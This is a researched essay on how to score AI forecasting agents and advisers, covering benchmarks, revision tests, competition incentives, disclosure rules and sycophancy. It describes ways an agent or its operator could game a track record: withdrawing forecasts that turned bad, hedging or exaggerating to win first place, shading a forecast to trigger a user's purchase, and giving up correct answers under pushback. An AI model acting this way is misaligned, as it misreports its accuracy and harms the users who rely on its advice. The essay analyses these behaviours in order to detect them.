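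The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Metaculus ranked the bots by the sum of their spot peer scores, so that a bot couldn't win with a few lucky answers. The bots that finished 21st and 41st would have been in the top five by average score, but they had answered only 137 and 51 questions. The winner, GreeneiBot2, answered 288.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench leaves almost no time for revisions. Every two weeks it holds a round of 500 questions, half from prediction markets and similar platforms and half about data such as share prices or temperatures. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds write in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* that the organizers publish the questions at midnight UTC and teams have until the end of that day to submit. The organizers publish the forecasts a day later, begin scoring them after 14 days, and add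 the agent to the main leaderboard after 50 days.

Dominus reports that an agent must answer 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and that ForecastBench enters a forecast of 50% for any question the agent misses. In a round of 500 questions, an agent could miss 25. It gains nothing by skipping questions on purpose, because it could have entered 50% itself. The deadline also prevents it from waiting weeks for news and then choosing which questions to miss.

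Bench to the Future 3 (BTF-3) uses questions that have already been resolved, so FutureSearch, the company that created the test, can score forecasts immediately. According to Epoch AI, agents research 1,907 such questions using a frozen copy of the web, so they can't look up the answers. An agent gets one frozen set of information for each question, so it can't revise a forecast in response to later news.

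This is more a design choice than a limit of testing on past questions. Ye and colleagues, and Goel and colleagues, also used past events, but gave agents more news as the simulated date advanced. That approach can test revisions without waiting months for outcomes, but it leaves more room for private selection, because a developer who knows the outcomes can try many versions of an agent and publish the best result.

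### AI agents against the best human forecasters

Both Metaculus and ForecastBench now find the best AI systems close to top human forecasters. Metaculus had a team of 10 professionals answer 99 of the 297 questions and hid their forecasts from the bots. On yes-or-no questions, it compared the professionals' median forecast with the median forecast of a team of top bots. It used similar methods to combine forecasts on other types of question. It had picked the bots using the questions the professionals did not answer, so luck on the 99 shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team.

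The bot team scored −1.25 against the professionals (95% confidence interval −4.87 to +2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. If the professionals gave the correct answer a 60% chance, a 20-point gap would mean the bots gave it about 49%, and a 1.25-point gap would mean they gave it about 59%.

The professionals still did better as individuals. Nine of the 10 beat every bot when Metaculus added up each forecaster's scores. The comparison is less clear by average score. The bot Preseen-Chestnut came 15th in the combined ranking after answering only 71 of the 99 questions, but its average would have put it fifth among the top 20. Its high average could reflect skill, luck or easier questions.

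The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, came to a similar conclusion less directly. The top system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. A test of whether Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall gave a p-value of 0.41, which is not good evidence of a difference. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally accurate, and the institute warns that its confidence intervals overlap substantially.

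The human forecasts on ForecastBench date from 2024, so the institute has to adjust for the difficulty of questions that the superforecasters never saw. It planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. The Metaculus comparison is more convincing because both sides answered the same questions, although 99 questions are too few to detect a small difference.

ForecastBench also shows that a published score can change when the forecasts don't. Dominus found that the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Their lead over the market, measured by the Brier score, had stayed at 0.0173. The published score fell because it also depends on the average difficulty of all resolved market questions, which had risen. Someone who compared the superforecasters'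 April score with Cassi's August score of 76.6 would wrongly think that Cassi was still behind.

### Entries that follow the market price

Agents on ForecastBench can get a fairly good score by copying market prices. For each market question, the data file includes the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, cited an earlier finding by the benchmark's own researchers in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (April 2026). When they gave OpenAI's GPT-4.5 the market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly.

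In August 2026, Dominus calculated the score that an agent would get by submitting the price unchanged:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, with the price | 68.1 |
| An agent that copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The test models gained more than 16 points from seeing the market price, but would have done better by copying it. Of 527 entries with enough resolved market questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price they had been shown. After Dominus corrected for the number of entries tested, none was significantly more accurate than the price.

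Cassi and the superforecasters beat the price when tested individually, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these tests need no correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. This argument holds for the superforecasters, whom the researchers recruited before anyone knew their scores on these questions. It is weaker for Cassi, because the institute named it for its high ranking on the same benchmark, and many of the same questions probably contributed to both results.

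A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying, since a good forecaster often agrees with a good market. For one anonymous entry, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price, but the team may have reached some of them independently. The superforecasters also saw the prices and sometimes used them. Copying is a good way to produce forecasts, but readers need to see the score from copying market prices beside the agent's score, so that they don't pay for forecasts they could get free from the market.

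ForecastBench partly corrects for copying by measuring each question's difficulty with the market price on the day forecasts are due. That price is more accurate than the older one in the file, with an average Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084, so an agent that copies the older price scores slightly worse than the market. An agent that looks up the current price can avoid this penalty.

### Good Judgment's objection

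More broadly, Good Judgment complains that ForecastBench doesn't measure how well forecasters update. It also objects that the superforecasters worked under time pressure and without their usual teams. The company has an interest here because it sells human forecasts, but it is right about updating, which a test that takes one forecast on one day can't measure. In the Good Judgment Project, people who had become superforecasters made an average of 5.1 forecasts per question, and their forecasts were much more accurate in a question's last week than in its first.

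People might not outperform AI agents even if the benchmark measured updating, because the agents also become more accurate as news arrives and can update more often. The comparison remains open without repeated forecasts from both groups on the same live questions.

A separate concern is the number of attempts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who expected some AI system eventually to pass the human score "by chance", because developers can enter new systems every two weeks. As with the 100 guessing agents, one of many entries can score well by luck, so first place on ForecastBench is weaker evidence than a good score from a system chosen in advance.

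### Five moments in the life of a market

An agent's advantage over the market depends heavily on when it forecasts. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested 10 language models on 150 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. The models forecast each question at five points in its life, with and without web search, making 15,000 forecasts in all. They never saw the market price.

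The researchers compared each model with the market using

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score).

A positive number means the model beat the market, and −1 means its Brier score was twice the market's. The table shows results with web search for four of the models, and the average for all 10.

| Share of the market's life elapsed | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi-k2.5 | Qwen3-235B | Average of all 10 | Models that beat the market |
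|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.167 | +0.085 | +0.118 | −0.132 | −0.01 | 4 |
| 25% | +0.059 | −0.095 | −0.022 | −0.401 | −0.20 | 1 |
| 50% | −0.136 | −0.344 | −0.311 | −0.955 | −0.49 | 0 |
| 75% | −0.165 | −0.595 | −0.579 | −1.018 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 99% | −0.829 | −0.960 | −0.942 | −1.334 | −1.11 | 0 |

The models' forecasts could have improved even as their scores relative to the market got worse. If the market's Brier score was 0.20 at the start and 0.02 at the end, Claude's would have been about 0.17 at the start and 0.04 at the end. Claude's forecasts would have improved greatly but gone from better than the market's to worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that early prices reflect few traders, so a model that searches the web can find public information the market has missed. Later, the market follows the news more closely than an agent that searches only occasionally.

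The models also did best on questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. Seven of the 10 beat the market on these questions, and Claude's skill was +0.301. All 10 did much worse than the market on questions priced below 10% or above 90%. An operator could therefore make an agent look better by choosing questions priced near 50% and forecasting them soon after they open.

If the platform scores an agent by its gain over the current price and gives it zero when it is absent, Claude in this test would have done best to withdraw between the 25% and 50% points. It could have gotten the same result by copying the market from then on. Neither strategy would be dishonest, but a customer who saw only the agent's positive total might expect it to beat the market until resolution. The record should therefore show the agent's skill separately for early, middle and late forecasts.

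The exact figures warrant caution because Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and dividing the 150 questions by price or topic leaves small groups. The models date from around the end of 2025. Each forecast was a fresh attempt, so the study measures how well models forecast at different times rather than how well they revise an earlier view.

### Rules for agents that update at almost no cost

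Tournament organizers made many allowances for volunteers with limited time that most AI agents don't need. The Good Judgment Project filled in average scores for skipped questions because it couldn't expect people to answer more than 100 questions a season, whereas an agent can answer 500 in a day. A platform for agents can set a fixed list of questions and treat a missing answer as a rule violation, with a small allowance for crashes.

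Time-averaged scoring is also fairer to agents than to people. Metaculus worried that this scoring would penalize forecasters with good judgment who were too busy to update, but an agent's operator can schedule an update every morning. It is therefore fair to mark down an agent whose forecast is months out of date. But more work doesn't always improve a forecast. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, web search made the models' forecasts worse in six of the 50 combinations of model and date.

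An agent's withdrawal needs more explanation than a person's. A volunteer may be tired of following a question, but an agent's operator has to give some other reason, such as a shutdown or a broken data source. Automatic expiry wouldn't help much with agents. If human forecasts expired after a month, a renewal would suggest that the person had looked at the question again, but an agent's script could renew 1,000 forecasts without checking any of them.

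Defenses against copying matter more for agents, because a script can match the market price every minute. A hidden period works only if the agent can't find a similar price elsewhere, and many popular questions appear on several platforms. It is safer to use the spot score to test independent judgment early, and to compare later forecasts with the market price at the time.

The rules against lucky streaks apply unchanged to agents that update their forecasts, because each question still has only one outcome. More frequent updates would hardly have narrowed Metaculus' margin of error on the 99 shared questions, and the organizers would have needed more questions to do that.

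## What the pattern of revisions shows, and what penalties for revising cost

An agent that updates every morning produces about 90 probabilities for a three-month question, and the scorer compares all of them with a single outcome. Readers can also compare the probabilities with each other, which gives them evidence about the agent before the question resolves.

### Why nobody can predict an honest revision

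Suppose an agent forecasts 60% today and expects tomorrow's news to move it to 70% on average. It then already has reason to believe 70%, and should say so today. An agent that uses all its evidence can expect to revise its forecast, but it can't expect the revisions to raise or lower the forecast on average. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale:

expected value of pₜ₊₁, given everything known on day t = pₜ.

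Correct forecasts can fall more often than they rise. A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* imagines rolling a ten-sided die once a day for ten days and forecasting whether a 0 will come up. The correct forecast starts at 65%. If no 0 appears, it falls to 61%, 57%, 52% and so on down to zero. On the first day, the likely small fall is balanced by a 10% chance of a jump to 100%, since 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 61.3% is 65.1%, the starting forecast. Many questions with a deadline produce the same steady decline, which can look like slow updating even when each forecast is correct.

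### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turn the martingale property into a test. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a forecast. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For an honest forecaster,

expected sum of (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)² = expected fall in p(1 − p).

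The proof is short. For one revision, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals

(2pₜ − 1)(pₜ − pₜ₊₁).

The forecaster knows the first bracket on day t, and the second averages zero whatever has happened so far. Their product therefore averages zero, and so does the sum of these products over any number of revisions. A forecaster who changes their mind a lot should, on average, end up much more certain.

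Here are two sequences that start at 50% and end when the question resolves Yes:

| Sequence | Forecasts and outcome | Squared changes | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 70%, 40%, 60%, 80%, 100% | 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 | 0.25 |
| B | 50%, 80%, 40%, 80%, 40%, 100% | 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.36 | 0.93 |

Uncertainty falls by 0.25 in both. Sequence A moves by exactly that amount, while B moves nearly four times as much.

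B would be worrying if it were a regular pattern, but a single sequence proves little because the equation holds only on average. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, one after the other, and the question is whether both will land heads. The honest forecast starts at 25%, so the expected movement is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to zero and the movement is 0.06. If it lands heads, the forecast goes to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, and the movement is 0.31. These two cases are equally likely, so the movement averages 0.19 even though no single sequence has that value.

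Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 draft proves that an honest forecast starting at 50% has at most a 5% chance of moving by more than 2.07. Their calculations suggest that the true limit is about 1.31. Sequence B's movement is below both limits. It is even harder to tell from one question whether a forecast moved too little. The ten-sided die never shows a 0 in 35% of cases, and the movement is then only 0.05, a fifth of the expected amount.

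The test therefore needs many questions. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using it only when the total movement is at least 3, which takes about 12 resolved questions that started at 50%. Detecting a mild fault takes more questions. In their simulations of a forecaster who gave each piece of evidence somewhat too much weight, the test detected the problem 10% of the time with 10 questions and 62% with 100.

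### What the test catches and misses

An honest forecaster's ratio of movement to the fall in uncertainty should be close to 1. A higher ratio suggests that the forecaster overreacts to news or that the forecasts contain random noise. Noise is a particular risk for an agent that restarts its research every day. If its forecasts are randomly off by about 10 points, each revision adds about 0.02 to its movement. After 13 revisions without new information, noise alone has produced more movement than the 0.25 expected over the whole life of a question that starts at 50%.

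A ratio below 1 suggests that the agent updates too little or spreads its updates over time. Suppose news moves the true probability from 50% to 90%, but the agent reports 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on successive days to avoid an abrupt change. The squared changes on the way up sum to 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, instead of the 0.16 it would get by reporting 90% at once. Resolution adds 0.09 on average in both cases, so the total is 0.13 instead of 0.25, and the ratio is about 0.5.

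The test also detects when an agent loses its earlier research and bases each forecast only on the latest article. Calibration checks can miss this fault because the agent's 80% forecasts could still come true 80% of the time, but its forecasts would keep changing without becoming more certain.

However, an agent can pass the test without knowing much. Suppose an agent forecasts 60% on every question in a set and never revises, and 60% of the questions resolve Yes. At resolution, its average movement is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, which equals its initial uncertainty. The test also can't detect a bad revision that starts from exactly 50%, because 2p − 1 is then zero.

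Opposite errors can also cancel out. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. A forecaster with both faults could have a ratio of 1. Calculating the ratio separately for early and late revisions might reveal them.

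Forecasts of quantities, such as next year's oil price, are harder to test because they lack the 0% and 100% bounds that limit how far an honest probability forecast can keep swinging. The agent must therefore also state how uncertain it is, and checking only its central estimate is not enough. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) describes forecasts whose averages pass this check although the probabilities around them are miscalibrated.

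### Results for people, markets and language models

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to three large sets of forecasts:

| Source | Events | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 forecasters in the Good Judgment Project's tournament | 291 | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs, a site that updates win probabilities during baseball games | 11,753 | 0.93 |
| Betfair, a betting exchange, on sports events | 286,257 | 1.05 |

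The tournament forecasters' predictions moved 20% too much. The excess was partly a stable trait. Among the more active forecasters, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second. FanGraphs' predictions moved too little, perhaps because its algorithm relied on games from the previous ten years and baseball had changed. Removing the smallest trades brought Betfair's ratio down to 1.01.

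*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested whether one day's change in the crowd's forecast predicted the next day's on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. On most questions, changes tended to reverse, as they would if they were partly noise. On the questions with the most forecasters, changes showed a slight tendency to continue in the same direction, with a correlation of roughly 0.1, but this momentum was gone after two days. Old entries that hold back the crowd's average should produce momentum, so the problem seems small on Metaculus' busiest questions.

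For language models, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a model's current belief predicts its next change. They fitted the line

change in belief = M × current belief + constant

and called the slope M the Martingale Score. It should be zero. A positive score means that high forecasts tend to rise relative to low ones, so the model is reinforcing the view it started with. With a score of 0.04, a forecast that starts 50 points above another gains a further 2 points on it at each step of reasoning.

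The researchers gave forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket to six models and had them reason step by step with three sets of instructions. An asterisk marks scores that differ significantly from zero.

| Model | No special instructions | Told to challenge its first view | Told to defend its first view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.016* | 0.090* |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021* | 0.012* | 0.045* |
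| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034* | 0.035* | 0.076* |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076* | 0.007 | 0.034* |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035* | 0.013 | 0.074* |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018* | 0.028* | 0.052* |

All 18 scores were positive. When each model debated a copy of itself, none of the forecasting scores was significant. Scores for step-by-step reasoning averaged 0.10 on contested questions of opinion and 0.04 on forecasting. Setups with scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. For step-by-step forecasting, the trend line's Brier score was slightly better than that of a constant 50% forecast at a score of zero and worse at 0.04.

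GPT-4o estimated these beliefs from how confident the models sounded in their reasoning. The models did not state probabilities themselves. Random errors in GPT-4o's estimates of the starting belief would lower the score, so they can't explain the positive results. But a model's opening sentences may simply sound more tentative than its conclusion, which would raise the score. The models are also old now, and He and colleagues gave them no way to search for new evidence.

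Models can also revise too much in response to news. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compared giving models only the latest news item with giving them every item so far. Models given every item treated minor fluctuations as evidence and revised their forecasts even when the reference forecasters did not change theirs.

Large revisions can also correct real mistakes. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) recorded agents' probabilities at successive stages of their research and found that forecasts generally improved between the first and last stages. One agent gave a 98% chance that a price would reach $188 in a certain week, because it had found a high of $189.33. It then read that only prices after the market's creation counted, and its final forecast was 45%.

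The agent was right to revise, but the martingale property limits how often a forecast should fall this far. If a 98% forecast is calibrated, the chance of it ever falling to 45% or below is at most 0.02 / 0.55, or 3.6%. An agent whose forecasts do so on one question in ten is overconfident at first because it publishes before reading the rules.

### When the bad news leaves the record

Selective withdrawal makes an honest agent's remaining revisions predictable. Suppose an agent correctly forecasts a 60% probability on each of 1,000 questions. News then raises the probability to 80% on half of them and lowers it to 40% on the other half.

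| Questions | Number | Average revision | Average movement | Average fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability rises to 80% | 500 | +20 points | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Probability falls to 40% | 500 | −20 points | 0.04 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The full record passes both tests because the average revision is zero and movement equals the fall in uncertainty. If the agent instead withdraws the second group rather than revising it to 40%, and the platform removes those questions, every remaining revision is 20 points in the agent's favor, and the ratio of movement to the fall in uncertainty is 0.5.

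Readers could see that something was wrong with this record but couldn't identify the problem, because an overly cautious agent that had evidence for 80% on all 500 questions and opened at 60% would leave the same record. Readers might even admire the agent for being modest and so often right.

If the withdrawn forecasts stay on record, readers can tell the two agents apart. They can treat the market price at the time of each withdrawal, 40% in this example, as the agent's last forecast, and the average revision returns to zero. If there is no market price, they can wait for the outcomes and count the final step from 60% to 0% or 100% as a revision. The cautious agent has no withdrawals to add, so its drift remains.

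### What a penalty for revising would cost

Evidence from the Good Judgment Project suggests that if a platform responded to too much movement by penalizing revisions, it would discourage some of the best forecasters. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 people who answered 481 questions in the project's tournament. They grouped the forecasters by how often they updated and by how large their updates were, then scored each group on other questions, using Brier scores on the original 0-to-2 scale.

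| Updates | Infrequent | Frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.432 | 0.374 |
| Small | 0.394 | 0.292 |

The dividing line between frequent and infrequent updaters was 1.6 forecasts per question, and the line between small and large updates was 19 percentage points. People who made small, frequent updates did best by a wide margin and were also the best calibrated.

Suppose the platform applies a penalty of 0.01 per revision, on the modern Brier scale. An agent that revises its forecast from p to its new belief q improves its expected score by (p − q)² times the fraction of the question's duration that remains. At the start of a question, a revision is worth the penalty only if it changes the forecast by more than 10 points. Halfway through, the change has to exceed 14 points. Superforecasters' average update was 11 points, so the penalty would suppress many of the updates they made.

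A penalty based on the size of the change creates a different problem, because it encourages agents to report only part of a change in belief. If the platform adds the squared change to the agent's Brier score, an agent with one revision left that previously reported 50% and now believes 90% minimizes its expected total score by reporting 70%. The rule would produce the kind of smoothing that the movement test flags as suspicious.

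Rewarding small, frequent updates would not work either. The study shows that these two habits correlate with accuracy, but they seem to have different causes. People who made small updates had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. People who updated often were no better at first but improved more as the question went on, and they clicked on more news links. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's last forecasts with updates 30% smaller, scores worsened by up to 4%. Making the updates 20–30% larger improved scores by only 0.3%. An AI agent could also meet any quota for small updates by changing its forecast by a tenth of a point every day.

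These simulations suggest that forecasters moved slightly too little, while the movement test found that people in the same tournament moved too much. Both can be true, because a forecaster may overreact to minor news and still revise too little when something important happens, the combination that Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found.

Supporters of time-averaged scoring can reply that it already handles revision correctly. With weights fixed in advance, the score penalizes each day's error without penalizing revisions. An agent that forecasts 80% for the first half of a question and 10% for the second scores 0.325 if the answer is No, compared with 0.64 for staying at 80%. The error in the first half still counts, as it should, because users relied on the 80% forecast.

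This reply is convincing about the score, and a platform that uses fixed weights needs no extra penalty. The movement ratio is more useful as a diagnostic, published beside the score once an agent has about 100 resolved questions. If it counted toward the ranking, agents would have a reason to smooth their forecasts. Even when the score is fair, though, people may still think less of a forecaster who changes their mind.

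### Forecasters who fear looking inconsistent

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, model a manager who wants to look like a fast learner. At first the manager exaggerates new information, because strong reactions suggest good private knowledge. Later the manager becomes too conservative to change an investment when new information calls for it. Applied to forecasting, the model implies that a forecaster would make bold predictions early in its record and later resist revising, even if it understood the evidence perfectly.

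*Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2026) shows how a platform could make this worse. Two experts each make a forecast, receive new evidence and forecast again. Their pay depends on how able they seem once the outcome is known. When the new evidence contradicts the old, the more able expert follows it, while the less able one may repeat the first forecast to protect a reputation for good judgment. Learning that a colleague agreed with the first forecast makes repeating it more attractive.

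In Lukyanov's model, the platform can get more accurate decisions by showing the expert, before the revision, some of a colleague's agreements and none of the disagreements. An expert who is shown nothing can then infer that the colleague may have disagreed, which makes a weaker expert more willing to revise. The gain is small. In one example, it is about three more correct decisions per thousand than with full disclosure. If missing an event is treated as nine times as bad as a false alarm, never showing the colleague's view can work better. Small rewards for accuracy don't remove the advantage of selective feedback.

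Neither model was built for AI agents, which have no pride to discourage them from revising. But an operator may adjust an agent to look steady if customers complain about reversals. The movement test could help detect this, since smoothing forecasts for appearances should push the agent's ratio below 1. Some language models have the opposite fault and abandon a correct answer when a user objects.

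### When only first place pays

Competitions for a single prize distort forecasts even if each forecast gets a proper score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports 95%, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Exaggerating worsens her expected score but quadruples her chance of the prize.

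Some forecasters choose their predictions to win prizes. The winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting competition on Kaggle, a site for data science contests, modeled both the games and what other competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

The leader can have the opposite incentive. Suppose one agent knows that the favorite in each of ten games has a 90% chance of winning, and its only rival reports 50% for every game. If the agent reports 90%, it beats its rival when at least eight favorites win and ties when seven do. If it reports 70%, it needs only seven to beat its rival and six to tie. Hedging raises its chance of first place from 96% to 99%, counting a tie as half a win.

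Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that this problem can persist even in long competitions, contrary to what many people assume. When one forecaster is much better informed than the rest, there is no equilibrium in which everyone is approximately honest, however many events there are. But they also prove that two forecasters will both be approximately honest if each thinks they could win and is unsure enough about the other's forecasts and the outcomes.

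An agent that can revise has more opportunity to do this, because it can wait to see its ranking. Near the end of a tournament, an agent that is behind might move an honest 70% to 95%. On average, this revision and the outcome together produce movement of about 0.34, while uncertainty falls by only 0.21. The ratio of 1.6 would stand out if the agent made such revisions often.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no fixed rule for choosing a winner always makes honesty strictly best. Their solution is a lottery. With two forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

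½ + ½ × (rival's Brier score − own Brier score).

Each forecaster maximizes their chance of winning by minimizing their expected Brier score, so honesty is best. In the example, the forecaster who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning if she says so and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%. But a single lottery barely favors the better forecaster. A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. This version rewards honesty only if forecasters believe that the events are unrelated.

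Monroe and colleagues note that organizers rarely use such methods. For AI agents, awarding the prize by lottery would also solve only part of the problem, because customers would still tend to hire the agent at the top of the leaderboard, and for most operators that business is worth more than the prize.

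## Advice that people act on before it is withdrawn

A tournament forecaster who makes a mistake usually loses only points. An AI adviser's customers may spend money or change jobs on its advice, often long before anyone knows whether the advice was right. The adviser also makes claims in conversation, where nobody has set a deadline or a rule for resolving them.

People act on AI advice, at least in part. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees invested a hypothetical pension balance, with a bonus for good performance, and then each saw one of two portfolios recommended by an AI. Afterward, 81% changed their investments, and almost all of these people moved toward the recommendation, typically about halfway. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships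 after 20-minute conversations.

Some decisions are harder to influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some discussed it first with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with a person. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. People may be surer of their views on charity than on pension funds.

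Users can't easily track an AI's accuracy themselves. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that feedback on financial, dietary or career advice may come late, and that some historical, personal and political questions are never settled.

### Scoring what the user was told

Suppose a caterer asks an AI adviser whether the city will approve a summer festival. The city will decide in 100 days, and the adviser says there is an 80% chance of approval. On day 10, the caterer spends $6,000 on equipment she can't return. She will take in $10,000 if the festival goes ahead and nothing if it doesn't, so at 80% her expected profit is $2,000. On day 100, the adviser lowers its estimate to 20%. The city refuses permission the next day, and she loses the $6,000.

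| Method | Forecast scored | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Final forecast | 20% | 0.04 |
| Time average | 80% for 99 days, 20% for one day | 0.634 |
| Score at reliance | 80% | 0.64 |

The score at reliance measures the accuracy of the forecast the user had when she decided. Here it almost equals the time average, but only because the adviser revised its forecast so late. If the adviser had moved to 20% on day 11, the time average would have been 0.10, and the time-weighted score that Goel and colleagues use would also have been better. But the caterer would still have lost her $6,000, and the score at reliance would still be 0.64.

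In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that accuracy matters most just before a decision, which may come well before the outcome. They also prefer forecasts that change less, partly because a business may be unable to cancel orders it placed based on an earlier forecast. Scoring the forecast that was current when someone relied on it captures that cost without penalizing revisions that affected nobody.

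Calculating this score requires a log of what the adviser told each user and when, when any correction reached the user, and when the user decided. If the adviser changes its public forecast to 20% but doesn't tell the caterer, the forecast that counts for her is still 80%. When many people use the same forecast, each decision can count once. If 90 people act on the 80% forecast and 10 decide after hearing 20%, the average score is 0.58.

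Scoring an adviser only on the forecasts that users act on would create a new way to cheat. The caterer breaks even at 60%, so she buys the equipment only if the adviser's forecast is at least that high. Suppose the adviser estimates the probability at 57% and is scored on its improvement over a constant 50% forecast. If it forecasts 57%, she buys nothing and it scores zero. If it forecasts 60%, she buys the equipment and its expected score is 0.004, although she can expect to lose $300.

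The remedy is to score the forecast even when the person decides not to act. If the caterer has to decide by day 10, the scorer can grade whatever forecast she has that day, whether or not she buys. The adviser then expects a score of 0.0049 from an honest 57%, which is better than 0.004. The decision date has to be fixed before the adviser answers. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) similarly recommends that evaluators of weather warnings choose the weights in advance and ideally tell the forecasters what they are.

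Even this score doesn't measure how much the advice helped. Forecasts of 59% and 61% would have scored 0.35 and 0.37, but only the second would have cost the caterer $6,000. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared a machine-learning weather model with a conventional one on several weather-dependent decisions. Better forecasts did not reliably lead to better decisions, and the ranking of the models could change even between similar tasks. An adviser's record should therefore show users' gains and losses beside its score, where these can be determined.

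### What brokerages must say when they stop covering a company

US brokerages must already tell customers when they stop covering a company. *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, a rule from FINRA, the body that oversees these firms, requires them to do so promptly and through the channels they normally use for research. They must include a final report, comparable in scope and detail to earlier ones, with a final recommendation or rating. If that is impracticable, the firm must instead explain why it is ending coverage.

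This makes it harder for analysts to drop a stock quietly instead of downgrading it. However, the rule doesn't set how often a firm must publish, so an analyst could keep a company on the list and write nothing about it. The final report also doesn't have to assess whether the earlier ratings were any good.

Another requirement lets customers partly judge that for themselves. Once a firm has rated a stock for at least a year, its reports on the company must include a graph of the share price, marked with the date of each rating and each change. The graph goes back three years, or to the first rating if that is more recent. A reader can see, for example, that the firm rated the stock "buy" at $50 and switched to "sell" at $20.

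Most AI advice would fall outside this rule, which covers brokerages' written research on shares and excludes anything sent to fewer than 15 people. But an AI adviser could send a similar notice. The caterer's might read:

> On day 1, we told you there was an 80% chance that the city would approve the festival. We now think the chance is 20%, because the fire department has objected. If you have not yet bought equipment, we suggest reconsidering the purchase. If you have, we suggest asking the supplier today whether you can cancel.

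The notice repeats the original claim so that the adviser can't quietly soften it. An adviser that is shutting down should also give its last probability and its reason for stopping, as a brokerage would. Everyone who received the claim should get the notice at the same time. FINRA bars firms from giving research to favored customers first, and an adviser that warned its premium subscribers an hour early would let them sell to people who hadn't yet been warned.

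A retraction has to be worded bluntly. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) studied how language models correct users' false statements and tested the effect on 300 crowdworkers. Even when the models pushed back, readers could take the reply as neutral or as agreement. A retraction that begins by praising the user's plan could easily be misread in the same way.

Users who received frequent notices would soon learn to ignore them. The adviser could ask each user at what probability they would change their decision, and send a notice only when its forecast crosses that probability. The caterer would then get a notice when the forecast moves from 62% to 58%, but not when it moves from 80% to 75%.

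### Answers that change when the user objects

An adviser may also retract a claim just because the user doesn't like it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes this behavior, known as sycophancy, as abandoning a correct answer in response to pushback that contains no new evidence. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), chat models in earlier studies gave up correct answers on 10% to 80% of items when asked questions such as "Are you sure?" The rate varied with the model and the wording of the challenge.

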